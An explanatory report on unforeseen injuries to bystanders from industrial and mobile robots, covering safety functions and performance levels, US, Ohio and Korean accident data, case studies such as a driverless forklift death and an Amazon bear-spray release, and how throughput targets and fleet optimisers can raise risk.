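# Avoiding unforeseen harms to bystanders from autonomous industrial robots

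## Robots, bystanders and the meaning of "unforeseen"

Industrial robots are programmable machines that move goods, parts and tools in factories, warehouses and mines. Firms install them largely to increase throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time. Many are heavy or fast enough to kill, and some people near them have no part in the work, such as a cleaner, a visiting electrician or a colleague walking to the canteen. *Robotics in the Workplace*, an overview from NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, reports 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. It adds that the newer risks of robots working close to people "may not yet be fully understood".

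Protecting those people involves both guarding against specified hazards and preparing for unforeseen harm. A specified hazard is a source of harm that someone has written down and designed a protection against. Unforeseen harm is an injury that happens in a way the people who designed or installed the robot did not list, or listed and wrongly ruled out. A firm can guard against every specified hazard without preparing for unforeseen harm.

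### How far each machine chooses its own actions

The vocabulary published by ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means the machine's ability to perform intended tasks based on its current state and what it senses, without human intervention. Because autonomy comes in degrees, it helps to ask which decisions people have left to each machine.

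A fixed arm has a stationary base and a jointed limb that carries a tool such as a gripper or welding torch. It repeats a series of positions that a programmer has taught it, but it can still surprise people. According to OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the US workplace regulator's guide for its inspectors, programs often contain movements that happen only rarely, and one program can call up another with a different speed. Some newer arms also adjust their movements to what their sensors detect, which widens the range of things they may do next.

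A collaborative robot, an arm that shares space with people, is mechanically much like other industrial arms, but it slows or stops as someone approaches, or limits the force of any contact. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current safety standard for industrial arms, avoids the term on the ground that only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that limits its contact force is still dangerous if it holds a sharp blade. OSHA warns that even robots with a payload of about 3 kilograms can end up in very dangerous applications.

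An automated guided vehicle follows a fixed route set by markers or outside commands. ISO (2025) puts driverless industrial trucks under the same heading in its draft revision of the vocabulary. An autonomous mobile robot carries a map and chooses its own path around obstacles. Driverless forklifts can be either type, and they also carry raised loads. The driverless haul trucks used in open-pit mines weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded. Most of them have little choice of route because they follow mapped lanes under a central dispatch system.

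A humanoid is a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human. Its shape is a poor guide to how autonomous it is, because one humanoid may replay a recorded motion all day while another uses learned software to choose where to walk and how to grip. A walking humanoid can pose the hazards of a robot arm anywhere it goes, and one with two legs can fall on someone when it loses power.

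### Bystanders, and what a fence does for them

A bystander is anyone a robot could hurt who is not taking part in its task. Job title does not determine who is a bystander, so a technician repairing one robot is a bystander to another robot passing behind her. Drivers of other vehicles are bystanders too.

Safety documents do not always make this distinction. ISO assumes a workplace that excludes the public, and the introduction to its standard calls all the working adults allowed inside "operators". This simplifies drafting but hides a practical difference. Someone who runs the robot has had training, knows roughly what it will do next and can usually reach a stop button. The cleaner may have none of these advantages. OSHA similarly notes that people who enter a robot's space without authorisation may not know the hazards, the safeguards, or whether the safeguards are switched on.

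A fence protects bystanders from most of the dangers of a fixed robot arm. Engineers can work out the maximum space, the volume that the arm, its tool and its workpiece can sweep through, and build a barrier around it. Opening the gate trips a switch that stops the arm. The remaining risks come from parts flung over the barrier, repair and cleaning work that must be done inside it, and overlaps with the space of a neighbouring machine. OSHA acknowledges that some bystanders will get in, and asks for awareness training for housekeeping and warehouse staff whose duties may take them past the fence.

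The same reasoning offers little protection when the robot is mobile. ISO defines a mobile robot's maximum space as the full volume it could in theory reach by travelling. A fence around that space would be the wall of the building, with the bystanders inside. Floor markers or limits in the robot's internal map can shrink the space, and a fence works if a warehouse reserves a whole floor for robots. Where people and robots share aisles, most of the protection has to be on the robot itself. Franklin, writing in *The Latest in Robot Safety Standards* as the robot standards director of a US trade association, describes the change as a different mindset, in which the firm installing mobile robots has to assess the entire facility where they will operate.

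### Task software and safety functions

Such a machine has two layers of control. One layer, the task software, plans the work by choosing the next pallet, the route and the speed, and its designers tune it for output. On an autonomous mobile robot, this layer usually also handles steering around obstacles.

The other layer consists of safety functions. A safety function is a control function, such as stopping when a person comes near, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. In a typical one, a laser scanner monitors a protective field, the area in which a detected object makes the robot slow or stop. When something enters the field, the scanner sends a signal to a small, separate piece of safety logic, which needs no information about the robot's load or schedule. That logic acts on the switches feeding the motors, and the robot goes into its safe state, usually standing still with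 its drives held.

IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how engineers keep a robot's task software separate from its safety software. In the most thorough arrangement, they write the two with separate tools and run them on separate controllers. Many firms use a single tool for both because it costs less. In that case, task software must not overwrite a safety variable, and safety signals must always have priority. For instance, the motors may run only when both the task software and the safety logic permit it. Engineers may not join the two signals with a logical OR, because the task software alone could then keep the robot moving towards a person.

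The division also explains why programming a robot to move slowly does not by itself make it safe. If safety depends on low speed, OSHA wants a safety function to check that the robot stays within the speed limit. A speed setting in the task software is not enough, because a later program change or software error can undo it.

### Performance levels

Safety functions can also fail, for example when a wire breaks, a relay sticks or a sensor stops detecting. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from acting when needed. Engineers give each function a performance level, from a to e, for how rarely it may fail dangerously. The failure ranges below come from IFA, and the last column converts them into years of non-stop running, at 8,760 hours a year.

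| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to one dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

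(The German insurers' association, DGUV, notes that the revised standard calls this figure an average frequency where it used to say probability, without any technical change.)

A dangerous failure at level d seems remote for one robot, but less so for a fleet. A hundred robots running day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year. If each has one safety function at level d, the expected rate across the fleet is between one dangerous failure in about eleven years and nearly one a year. Such a failure can hurt someone only if a person is in the way before anybody notices the fault.

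The level that a function needs depends on whether the injury could be irreversible, such as death or the loss of a limb, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long periods, and whether they could still get out of the way. IFA gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine, which needs level e because the knife can maim, the operator's hands are always close and escape is virtually impossible. For a shared aisle, frequency is the difficult factor to judge. An assessor who doesn't know about the night cleaners will underestimate it and set the required level too low, however precise the calculation that follows.

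The larger limitation is that the figure measures how often a function fails to do what its designers specified, and leaves out hazards the function was never designed for. A scanner that stops the robot for legs at ankle height may do so without fault and still miss a ladder leaning across the aisle at head height. The standard's definition of performance level, as quoted by the component maker IDEC, refers to performing a safety function "under foreseeable conditions".

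Specialists already know this. IFA writes that safety-related controls reduce risk only if someone defined the safety function correctly from the outset. It also separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, which come from mistakes in specification, design or use. The standard requires measures against systematic failures before a function can be assigned a level, but those measures are qualitative, and none of them adds a missing hazard to the list. A buyer who takes "level d" to mean the probability of an accident is therefore mistaken.

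### Three ways for a harm to be unforeseen

After an accident, people often say that nobody could have foreseen it. That can mean three different things, as this invented example shows. In a warehouse, an autonomous mobile robot carries film-wrapped pallets along an aisle day and night. Its scanner monitors a flat protective field about 20 centimetres above the floor, and the stop it triggers meets level d. In one year, the robot injures three people in that aisle.

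In March, a loose end of film trailing from a robot's pallet snags the handle of a cleaning cart parked against the racking. The field ahead of the robot is clear, so it drives on, and the cart swings into the cleaner. The firms involved overlooked this hazard because nobody at any of them had imagined that a load might catch on something.

In June a contractor lies down to check the bolts that hold the racking to the floor. His arm reaches into the aisle, below the scanner's field, and the robot drives over his hand. The written assessment had listed "person on floor, below scanner" but closed the entry on the grounds that no one works at floor level in this aisle. That was true on the day of the site visit, but the bolts are checked once a year.

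In October the night crew scrubs the floor. The robot's scanner detects a cleaner at the correct distance and the brakes come on at once, but the wheels slide on the wet concrete and the robot hits him. The manufacturer had measured the longer stopping distance on wet floors and printed a warning in the manual. The firm that installed the robot filed the manual but left the warning out of its own assessment, and the people on the floor did not know about the danger.

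The scanner, its logic and its switches worked correctly on all three occasions, so none of the injuries would appear in the failure figure for level d. OSHA warns more generally that changes in surrounding equipment can cause unexpected reactions "even if everything is working as designed and validated".

The three injuries call for different remedies. Preventing the film injury required either a wider search for hazards or a limit on the robot that works whatever the cause, such as a cap on pulling force. Reading the existing paperwork more carefully would not have helped. For the bolt check, someone needed to reopen a closed entry and ask whether its reason still held. A conversation would have been enough to prevent the wet-floor injury, which makes it probably the easiest of the three to prevent and the hardest to excuse.

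If an assessor records only the hazards that received a protection, an investigator cannot tell afterwards whether any other hazard was dismissed or overlooked. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a hazard such as trailing film looks obvious once it has hurt somebody.

### Who could have foreseen it

Whether a party can foresee a harm depends on what that party knows. The ISO standard for robot arms reflects this, as it covers misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer". A manufacturer cannot reasonably foresee a yearly bolt check in a building it has never seen, but somebody else could.

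The manufacturer designs the robot and knows its stopping distances, its blind spots and the conditions it was built for. It passes this knowledge on to the site mostly in written documents. It sells a robot arm as an incomplete machine, because an arm does no useful work without a tool.

The integrator is the firm that combines the robot with tools, fences, sensors and software for one site. It carries out the risk assessment, the documented procedure of identifying hazards, estimating their risk and deciding whether to reduce it. OSHA expects it to give the results to the employer. According to Franklin, the integrator of a mobile robot may also have to plan for hazards that arise when the site differs from the operating environment the manufacturer specified, as with the wet floor in the invented aisle.

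The employer runs the site and knows the cleaning rota, the contractors and the shortcut that everyone takes at shift change. American law also requires it to keep the workplace safe, and OSHA says that simply trusting the integrator is not enough. But the employer is in a weak position, because others have made the design decisions by the time the robot arrives. It is left mainly with training, procedures and protective equipment, which are generally the least effective measures. Franklin adds that ISO standards are not allowed to set requirements for users, so they do not address the employer, the party that knows most about who walks down the aisle.

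These roles can overlap. Some manufacturers install their own robots, and an employer that does its own installation takes on the integrator's duties as well. Where they are separate firms, the manufacturer's information on stopping distances and residual risk (the risk that remains after protective measures are taken) has to reach the people on the floor, and whoever writes the assessment has to learn the rotas and habits of those people. The October injury happened because the manufacturer's information did not reach the floor. In June, the injury happened because the integrator had not learned of the bolt check and wrote that nobody worked at floor level, although the employer had a contract for the check in its files.

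## What the accident record shows

Accident records contain little information about robot injuries, and even less about injuries to bystanders. In the years that researchers have studied, the system American agencies use to classify work injuries had no separate code for robots. Researchers have therefore had to search the written description of each accident for words such as "robot" or "driverless" and then read the matches one by one.

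### Four counts of robot injuries

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified the 41 American deaths by searching a federal census of fatal work injuries, which combines death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The word "robot" appeared in 36 of the 41 descriptions. Layne's search terms did not include "manipulator" or "AMR", the usual abbreviation for an autonomous mobile robot, and he believes he may have missed some deaths.

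Data on non-fatal injuries have to come from other sources. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses the Severe Injury Reports that employers must send to OSHA when a worker is hospitalized, has an amputation or loses an eye. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) uses insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries. A keyword search found 2,399 claims, and three reviewers read each one and accepted 1,076 as involving a robot. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) draws on accidents from South Korean government statistics and investigation reports.

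| Study | What it counts | Years | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Deaths, United States | 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 (83%) | 7 (17%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | Severe accidents, United States | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 (70%) | 23 (30%) |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims, Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 (87.1%) | 64 (5.9%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Injuries to operators, South Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 | no breakdown | no breakdown |

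(For the remaining 75 Ohio claims, the reviewers could not tell which kind of robot it was.)

Mobile robots account for 6% to 30% of recorded cases, depending on the source. Part of the difference is probably timing, since Sanders and colleagues cover the most recent years. The kind of workplace also explains part of it. Three-quarters of the Ohio claims came from manufacturing and only four claims from transport, warehousing and utilities, so the 5.9% figure is not good evidence that mobile robots are rarely involved in warehouse accidents.

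The reports to OSHA also show different injuries: fixed robots mainly severed fingers and broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues call for collision avoidance that can detect a single limb. The scanner in the invented warehouse aisle could not detect the contractor's arm resting on the floor.

### What the victims were doing

In 32 of the 41 American deaths (78%), the robot made direct contact with the person while moving under its own power. In at least 24 cases, someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of those case descriptions include the specific job, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs interrupt production, so workers can be tempted to do them with the power on.

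Layne also summarises some older investigations. In one, a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the arm struck him. In another, an unintended signal from a light sensor set a robotic platform moving towards the victim. A third worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools, when the moulding machine it served began its automatic cycle. All of these robots still had power, and a robot waiting for its next signal looks much the same as one that is switched off.

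Maintenance appears in 42% of the descriptions up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones. This may not be a real trend. As Layne points out, the census allowed much longer descriptions from 2011, and the people writing them may have begun to mention maintenance more often.

The Korean accidents look similar. Lee and colleagues place 43% of them in maintenance and 46% in normal operation, but their typical examples from normal operation are also interruptions, such as pulling out a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. They attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often reaching into a dangerous place, and much of that behaviour to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines.

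Insurance claims also cover many injuries that have little to do with a robot's movements. At least 202 of the Ohio claims involved a robot without power. When the same claims are sorted differently, 222 are for overexertion, including strains from repeatedly loading parts, which the pace of the work may have caused. Falls, slips and trips made up about a tenth of the claims and nearly 30% of the cost.

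Suresh and colleagues class three-quarters of the Ohio claims as involving collaborative applications. This category probably takes in many ordinary arms that people loaded or adjusted by hand, so the figure doesn't show how dangerous the newer arms sold for work alongside people are. The category includes tasks such as welding and material handling, and the claims begin in 2001, long before the 2012 and 2016 standards for collaborative arms.

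### Where the bystanders are

None of the four studies has a separate category for bystanders. Lee and colleagues count only injured operators, so they would leave out an injured cleaner who was passing by, unless an official had recorded the cleaner as an operator. In 13 of the accidents they counted, the direct cause was "random operation by others", which presumably means that somebody else started the robot while the victim was within its reach.

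The American death records do not show how many of the dead were bystanders. The closest category is a code for pedestrians in vehicle accidents, which applies to four deaths, but it would cover someone clearing a jam as well as someone walking past. Subtracting the 24 maintenance deaths does not give a count of bystanders either, because some of the other 17 people were probably operating the robot. The 24 may also include bystanders, because Layne noted whether maintenance was going on at the time, not whether the person who died was doing it.

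In Ohio, 22 claims came from janitors and cleaners. Some of them may have been bystanders, but others may have been cleaning the robot. The occupation is unknown for another 234 claims. Temporary-help agencies account for 114 claims, 98 of them from people working in factories. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often lack safety training and do not know the workplace well. In this respect they resemble bystanders, even when they share the robot's task.

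These files exclude people who are not at work. *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016) describes a security robot that reportedly ran over a small boy in a shopping mall. It was not an industrial robot, but a child injured by one while visiting a factory would also be missing from the occupational statistics.

Most of the victims whose activity is known were therefore working on or with the robot, but this does not show that bystanders are safe. Layne judged that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which firms usually keep behind fences. Because fences keep bystanders away, the record would include few of them even if unfenced robots were dangerous. It is a poor guide to the risk in aisles that people and robots share.

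The record also lags behind current robots. The latest accidents in the four studies date from 2022, so none of the studies includes the 2025 death at a Stellantis plant. The studies count only accidents that hurt someone, so they would also leave out near misses, such as one with an autonomous haul truck in 2021.

### Why the counts give no rate

An injury count measures danger only when it is divided by exposure, ideally the hours people spent near robots. None of the four studies does this. Suresh and colleagues say they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers.

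The missing count of robots in use can change which kind looks more dangerous. If Ohio had 20,000 fixed robots and 1,000 mobile ones (both numbers are invented), the 937 and 64 claims would come to 4.7 per hundred fixed robots and 6.4 per hundred mobile ones, and the mobile robots would look more dangerous. With 2,000 mobile robots, their rate would be 3.2 and they would look safer. Claims per robot is still a crude measure, because it treats a robot in an empty hall the same as one in a crowded aisle.

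Ohio claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology helped, which is plausible, but claims also fall when fewer people work near robots, when employers leave the state fund to insure themselves, and when workers are afraid to file. Most very large employers were already insuring themselves, so the biggest plants are largely missing from the data. The pandemic also closed many factories for weeks in 2020.

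The United States had seven to nine robot-related deaths in each of the five periods that Layne compares, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories even roughly followed the world trend, deaths per robot fell. There were only 41 deaths in 26 years, seven of them from mobile robots, which is too few to conclude much more.

Comparisons between countries are weaker still. Lee and colleagues write that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but they do not adjust for how many robots each country uses. They also name 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, although their data begin in 2009. This error does not affect the total of 369, but it is a reason for some caution about the yearly figures.

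### A driverless forklift in Washington State

Investigations of single accidents give the order of events, which the counts leave out. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) summarises one from Washington State, where a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water-bottling company in 2015.

The forklift steered by laser, using reflectors placed around the warehouse. When its sensors detected something in its path, it stopped and sounded an alarm. Once the path was clear, it drove on by itself. The manufacturer required anyone removing an obstruction to put the forklift into emergency stop first, which would have prevented the restart.

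The coordinator heard the alarm. Investigators believe that a piece of plastic had torn off a pallet and caught on the forks, and that he tried to pull it free without using the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area that the sensors covered. When the plastic came free, the forklift resumed operating and the forks came down, crushing him against the vehicle. He died of his injuries.

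It was wrong to assume that a clear path meant nobody was in danger. The sensors guarded against the machine driving into a person, but in this accident the forks came down on one. The manufacturer's instruction also relied on the assumption that someone who came to remove a scrap of plastic would remember to stop a machine that was already standing still.

The investigators recommended that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into their written procedures, train workers to follow them, and use refresher courses and spot checks to make sure they do. These measures are sensible, but they all depend on workers doing the right thing every time. The investigators did not recommend using forklifts that stay still until a person restarts them.

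Schoonover and colleagues also describe an operator of a remote-controlled demolition robot who was moving its power cable when he bumped the controller against the machine. The robot, which was not in emergency stop mode either, moved and pinned him to a wall.

Whether the dock coordinator was a bystander is debatable. He had no part in the forklift's task until he stepped in to clear the plastic, and his death would probably count as a maintenance accident in the statistics. When a robot is obstructed, the nearest person may try to clear the obstruction without a technician's training.

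### A haul truck and a water cart

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from Western Australia's workplace regulator, WorkSafe WA, analyses a collision that more clearly involved a bystander. It happened during a night shift at an open-pit mine where autonomous trucks were hauling waste.

A control-room operator directed one of the trucks to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop were in the control system, but no signs or markings showed them on the ground, and nobody had told the drivers of other vehicles what the intersection was for.

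A water cart, a tanker that wets the roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way. Its driver did not know that the truck was about to turn, and tried to get out of the way on realising it. The truck's sensors detected the cart, but the truck was travelling at about 40 km/h (11 metres per second) and could not respond in time. The collision badly damaged the truck and left the driver with minor injuries.

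People at the mine had treated a route as ready on the ground once it was ready in the control system. This made no difference to the autonomous trucks, which took their routes from that system, but the driver of the water cart relied on signs and on what colleagues had said.

The water cart had an awareness system that let its driver monitor the truck's intended path, but WorkSafe WA found that the driver was not fully aware of that path when the vehicles collided. The system relied on someone driving a heavy vehicle at night to keep checking for a turn at an intersection that was not marked on the road. An assessor could easily have overlooked this and accepted the system as a sufficient safeguard.

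WorkSafe WA also criticised how the mine managed changes to roads in the control system. Adding the loop to the map created the hazard, even though nobody altered the truck, its sensors or its brakes.

### A can of bear repellent

On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent discharged inside an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. Morris (2018), in *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital*, reported that day that the can had fallen off a shelf. By the next day, officials were instead saying that an automated machine had punctured it, as Youn (2018) reported in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*. Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 12/07/2018* (2018) gave both versions and treated the puncture as the corrected one.

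The correction also matters for the statistics, because researchers who search for the word "robot" would not find an accident recorded as a can falling off a shelf.

The can held 9 ounces of spray containing capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, and released it into a confined area on the third floor. Fifty-four workers had trouble breathing and felt burning in their throats and eyes. Twenty-four people went to five hospitals. *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (Nieto-Munoz, 2018) reports that one woman was in critical condition but that officials expected her to recover fully. Hundreds of people work in the building during a regular shift. A township spokesman quoted in NPR's *Robot Punctures Can Of Bear Repellent At Amazon Warehouse, Sickening Workers* said the spray affected only part of the third floor.

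A scanner that stops a robot when someone comes near would have made no difference, because the robot could hurt people without touching or approaching them. A fence would not have held back the spray. It was wrong to assume that a robot endangers only the people it can reach. Under that assumption, a punctured can would be only a minor loss of stock.

In 2015, a robot ran over a can of bear repellent at Amazon's warehouse in Haslet, Texas, according to WIRED, which relied on public records that the journalist Jessica Bruder had found for a book. Another can burst at an Indiana warehouse in 2018, apparently because someone dropped it. In Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn't its first*, an employee at the Indiana warehouse described the packaging as a clamshell that pops open when lifted.

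OSHA opened an inquiry into the Robbinsville accident, and a spokeswoman said it could take up to six months. It is unclear whether OSHA penalised or cleared Amazon over the can of bear repellent. FastDOL's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES INC*, a profile compiled from federal enforcement records, lists a follow-up inspection at the warehouse's address on 15 February 2019, with no violations, but does not connect it with the bear repellent. A second FastDOL profile for the warehouse, *AMAZON FULFILLMENT SERVICES*, lists five inspections, three violations and $11,687 in penalties, but gives no dates.

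The warehouse also had a history of incomplete injury and illness records. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Amazon fulfillment center receives $7K fine, hazard alert letters* reports that OSHA cited the warehouse for this in December 2015 after investigating a complaint. According to the business magazine CFO, the citation concerned at least 26 work-related cases. Nothing suggests that the missing entries involved robots, but gaps in the records make it harder for a firm to learn from its accidents. An OSHA area director said at the time that poor data "can mask patterns of injuries and illnesses".

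### Who knew, and what a better list would have caught

In all three accidents, someone had useful information beforehand. People may overlook a hazard, wrongly dismiss it, or know about it but not tell those at risk.

The forklift's manufacturer knew about the restart, since its rule about the emergency stop makes little sense otherwise. The investigators advised copying such rules into company procedures, which suggests that people at the dock had not received the information in a form they could use. The manufacturer may also have considered the hazard dealt with once the instruction was in place, which would make this a case of a wrongly dismissed hazard.

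A better list at the bottling company would have caught this hazard, because the manufacturer had already identified it. But the list might not have saved the man if the remedy it gave was another reminder to press the emergency stop. An ordinary list might also have left out human factors. Lee and colleagues examined three risk assessments from large Korean electronics firms, which contained 27, 10 and 33 hazards, and found that none considered workers' psychology or job stress. Such an assessment could include falling forks but omit the risk that a worker will hurry to get the line moving.

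The water cart accident was mainly a failure to pass on knowledge, because the control room knew the route and the driver did not. A longer list at the start of the project would not have included the loop, which did not exist yet. A general entry, such as "route in the control system with no markings on the ground", could have caught it, but only if someone had gone back to that entry whenever the map changed.

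Before 2015, everyone may have overlooked the hazard of a robot bursting a can of bear repellent. After the Haslet accident, at least some people at Amazon must have known that this could happen, and a list drawn from the company's own accidents would have included the hazard. It is not publicly known whether anyone considered that accident when assessing Robbinsville, so nobody outside the company can say whether its assessors missed the hazard or dismissed it.

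The accident record does not show that hazards nobody imagined are rare. Three accidents are too few to generalize from, and anyone who works backwards from an injury will usually find a person who could have known of the hazard. The statistics do not help either, because none of the four studies compares each accident with the risk assessment that came before it.

How broadly an assessor words an entry also matters. An entry for "bear repellent" would have covered the accidents at both Haslet and Robbinsville, but one for "anything in stock that could burst, leak or burn" would also have covered oven cleaner and battery packs. An assessor could have written the broader entry before any of these products had hurt someone.

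## How a throughput target can endanger people

Lee and colleagues traced much of the unsafe behaviour in the Korean accidents to haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines. These pressures often come from a target that somebody chose, such as pallets per hour or orders per shift. Such a target can unintentionally lead to injuries in four ways. The planning software may give weight only to finished work. Designers may give up protection to save time. People may have to keep up with the machines' pace. Staff judged on output may bypass safeguards that slow them down.

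### What a planner leaves out

Planning software scores each possible plan by a measure called the objective and picks the plan with the best score. If the objective is pallets delivered per hour, the software will pick a route past a blind corner over a clear route that takes a second longer. Startling a worker on a ladder doesn't lower the score. Shaking a load of glass jars doesn't either, unless broken jars count as undelivered. These are side effects, which are changes a system causes in its surroundings that are not part of its objective.

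A human driver with the same target might also cut the corner, but would probably slow down there after a scare. The software makes the same choice whenever the scores rank the options the same way, so a small risk per trip adds up across a fleet.

Amazon's DeepFleet, a current example of fleet optimisation, is a set of AI models trained on the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. *DeepFleet* (Amazon Robotics, 2025) lists the aims of coordinating a fleet as avoiding congestion and deadlock, maximising throughput and completing orders on time. The models learn to predict what each robot will do next, and the developers want to use those predictions to forecast congestion, choose routes and reschedule work.

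The models have variables for robots, floor locations and objects, but none for people. They represent a robot by its position, heading and goal, and by whether it is carrying anything. They represent the floor as a network of locations with uses such as travel, storage or charging. A robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The model that did best on most measures predicts a robot's next action from its recent history and from the 30 robots, 100 floor locations and 100 objects nearest to it.

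Amazon Robotics also measures congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose by getting in each other's way:

delay = (actual travel time − travel time without interference) ÷ actual travel time

If a group of trips takes 100 minutes and would take 80 with no other robots in the way, the congestion delay is 20%. On seven warehouse floors excluded from the training data, the best model predicted this share with a relative error of 3.4%. The developers call congestion delay a stand-in for the kind of measure they eventually want to optimise, but it doesn't include how close robots pass to people.

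Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* credits DeepFleet with a 10% gain in efficiency, which means faster and cheaper deliveries, but does not discuss people's safety. Amazon's launch announcement describes the 10% as an improvement in travel time. It mentions safety, but in connection with robots that take over heavy lifting and with Proteus, a mobile robot that moves among employees.

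None of this shows that DeepFleet is dangerous. Many of Amazon's mobile robots work inside restricted areas, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), and separate safety functions can stop a robot whatever its planner has chosen. The omission matters more if a firm uses a similar optimiser in aisles that robots share with people. The missing information would not be hard to supply, since Amazon Robotics says that one of its models could take in extra features such as no-go zones without changing the part that predicts the robots' actions. But somebody would still have to decide how much weight the optimiser should give to a person in the aisle.

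### Seconds saved in the design

Designers are tempted to make robots restart automatically because it saves running time. In an invented example, ten robots each stop forty times a shift because something is in the way. If someone has to walk over and press a button each time, which takes 90 seconds, the fleet loses ten hours of running time per shift. Robots that restart by themselves, as the forklift in Washington State did, recover most of that time.

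The harm may take years to appear, even though the gain is visible in the first week's output figures. With two shifts a day and 300 working days a year, the fleet restarts 240,000 times a year. If one restart in a million happens while somebody is under the load, we should expect this about once every four years. A trial of a few months would probably record the gain but no injuries.

Raising a robot's speed also trades safety for throughput. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second instead of 1.5 covers a 60-metre aisle in 30 seconds instead of 40, but its braking distance increases by 78%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Designers can also narrow the protective field so that the robot no longer stops for people walking beside it at a safe distance, but this leaves less room for someone who steps sideways.

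These changes may be acceptable if an engineer has checked each one against the robot's stopping distance and the people nearby. They are most worrying when someone makes them after the risk assessment to reach a target the robots have missed.

Faster robots don't always increase output. If robots already bring 60 pallets an hour to a packing station that can handle 50, speeding them up only lengthens the queue. A firm should find out which stage limits its output before it gives up any safety protection to make its robots faster.

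### A pace that people must match

In a conventional warehouse, workers walk between the shelves to collect goods. In many of Amazon's newer warehouses, robots bring the shelves to a worker who stands at a station. This saves long walks and heavy carrying, but it also removes some of the natural pauses between tasks, as Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026) notes. Will Evans, a reporter who investigated Amazon's injury records, said in Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* that workers who walked had to pick around 100 items an hour, while those served by robots had to pick up to 400. At 400 items an hour, a worker has nine seconds per item instead of 36.

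In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, drawing partly on records from more than 150 warehouses for 2016 to 2019. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, an account from Greenwood's university, George Mason, explains the study's two categories of injury. Severe injuries, such as broken bones and traumatic falls, cause people to miss work. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, often lead to lighter duties but not to missed work.

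The robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones than conventional warehouses. Whether the total rose or fell depends on the mix of severe and non-severe injuries. If a conventional warehouse had 60 severe and 40 non-severe injuries a year, a robotic one would have 36 severe and about 71 non-severe, raising the total from 100 to 107. The total rises whenever the conventional warehouse has more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones. A manager who counted only severe injuries, those with missed work, would still see a 40% improvement.

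Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to faster work. The rise was especially large around Prime Day (Amazon's yearly sale) and the winter holidays, when orders peak. In online posts, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting but reported much higher targets, in some cases two or three times the conventional pick rate. Both observations are consistent with a faster pace causing injuries, but neither is conclusive, because busy periods may also bring longer shifts and inexperienced temporary staff, and people who post online are not a random sample. They also do not show how much of the 77% rise is due to pace.

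Amazon's own research apparently reached a similar conclusion about pace. Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims* summarises a US Senate committee's account of two internal projects from 2020 and 2021. Project Soteria found a link between the speed of work and injuries. Project Elderwand estimated how many repetitive motions a worker could make before the risk of injury became substantial, and noted that quotas at the time exceeded that number. According to the committee, both projects recommended a slower pace and executives rejected the recommendation. An Amazon spokeswoman said the committee had relied on outdated documents.

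Amazon chose which warehouses received robots, so differences in the buildings' age, stock or staff could explain part of the comparison's result, unless the statistical analysis fully accounted for them. The data also come from only one company and end in 2019, before Amazon introduced robots such as Proteus.

Another problem is that the categories depend partly on what a manager does after an injury. A sprained wrist counts as severe if the worker stays at home and non-severe if the manager finds her a lighter job. If robotic sites had more light jobs to offer, some injuries there would have been recorded as non-severe without being any milder. In the invented warehouse, this could account for at most 24 of the 31 extra non-severe injuries.

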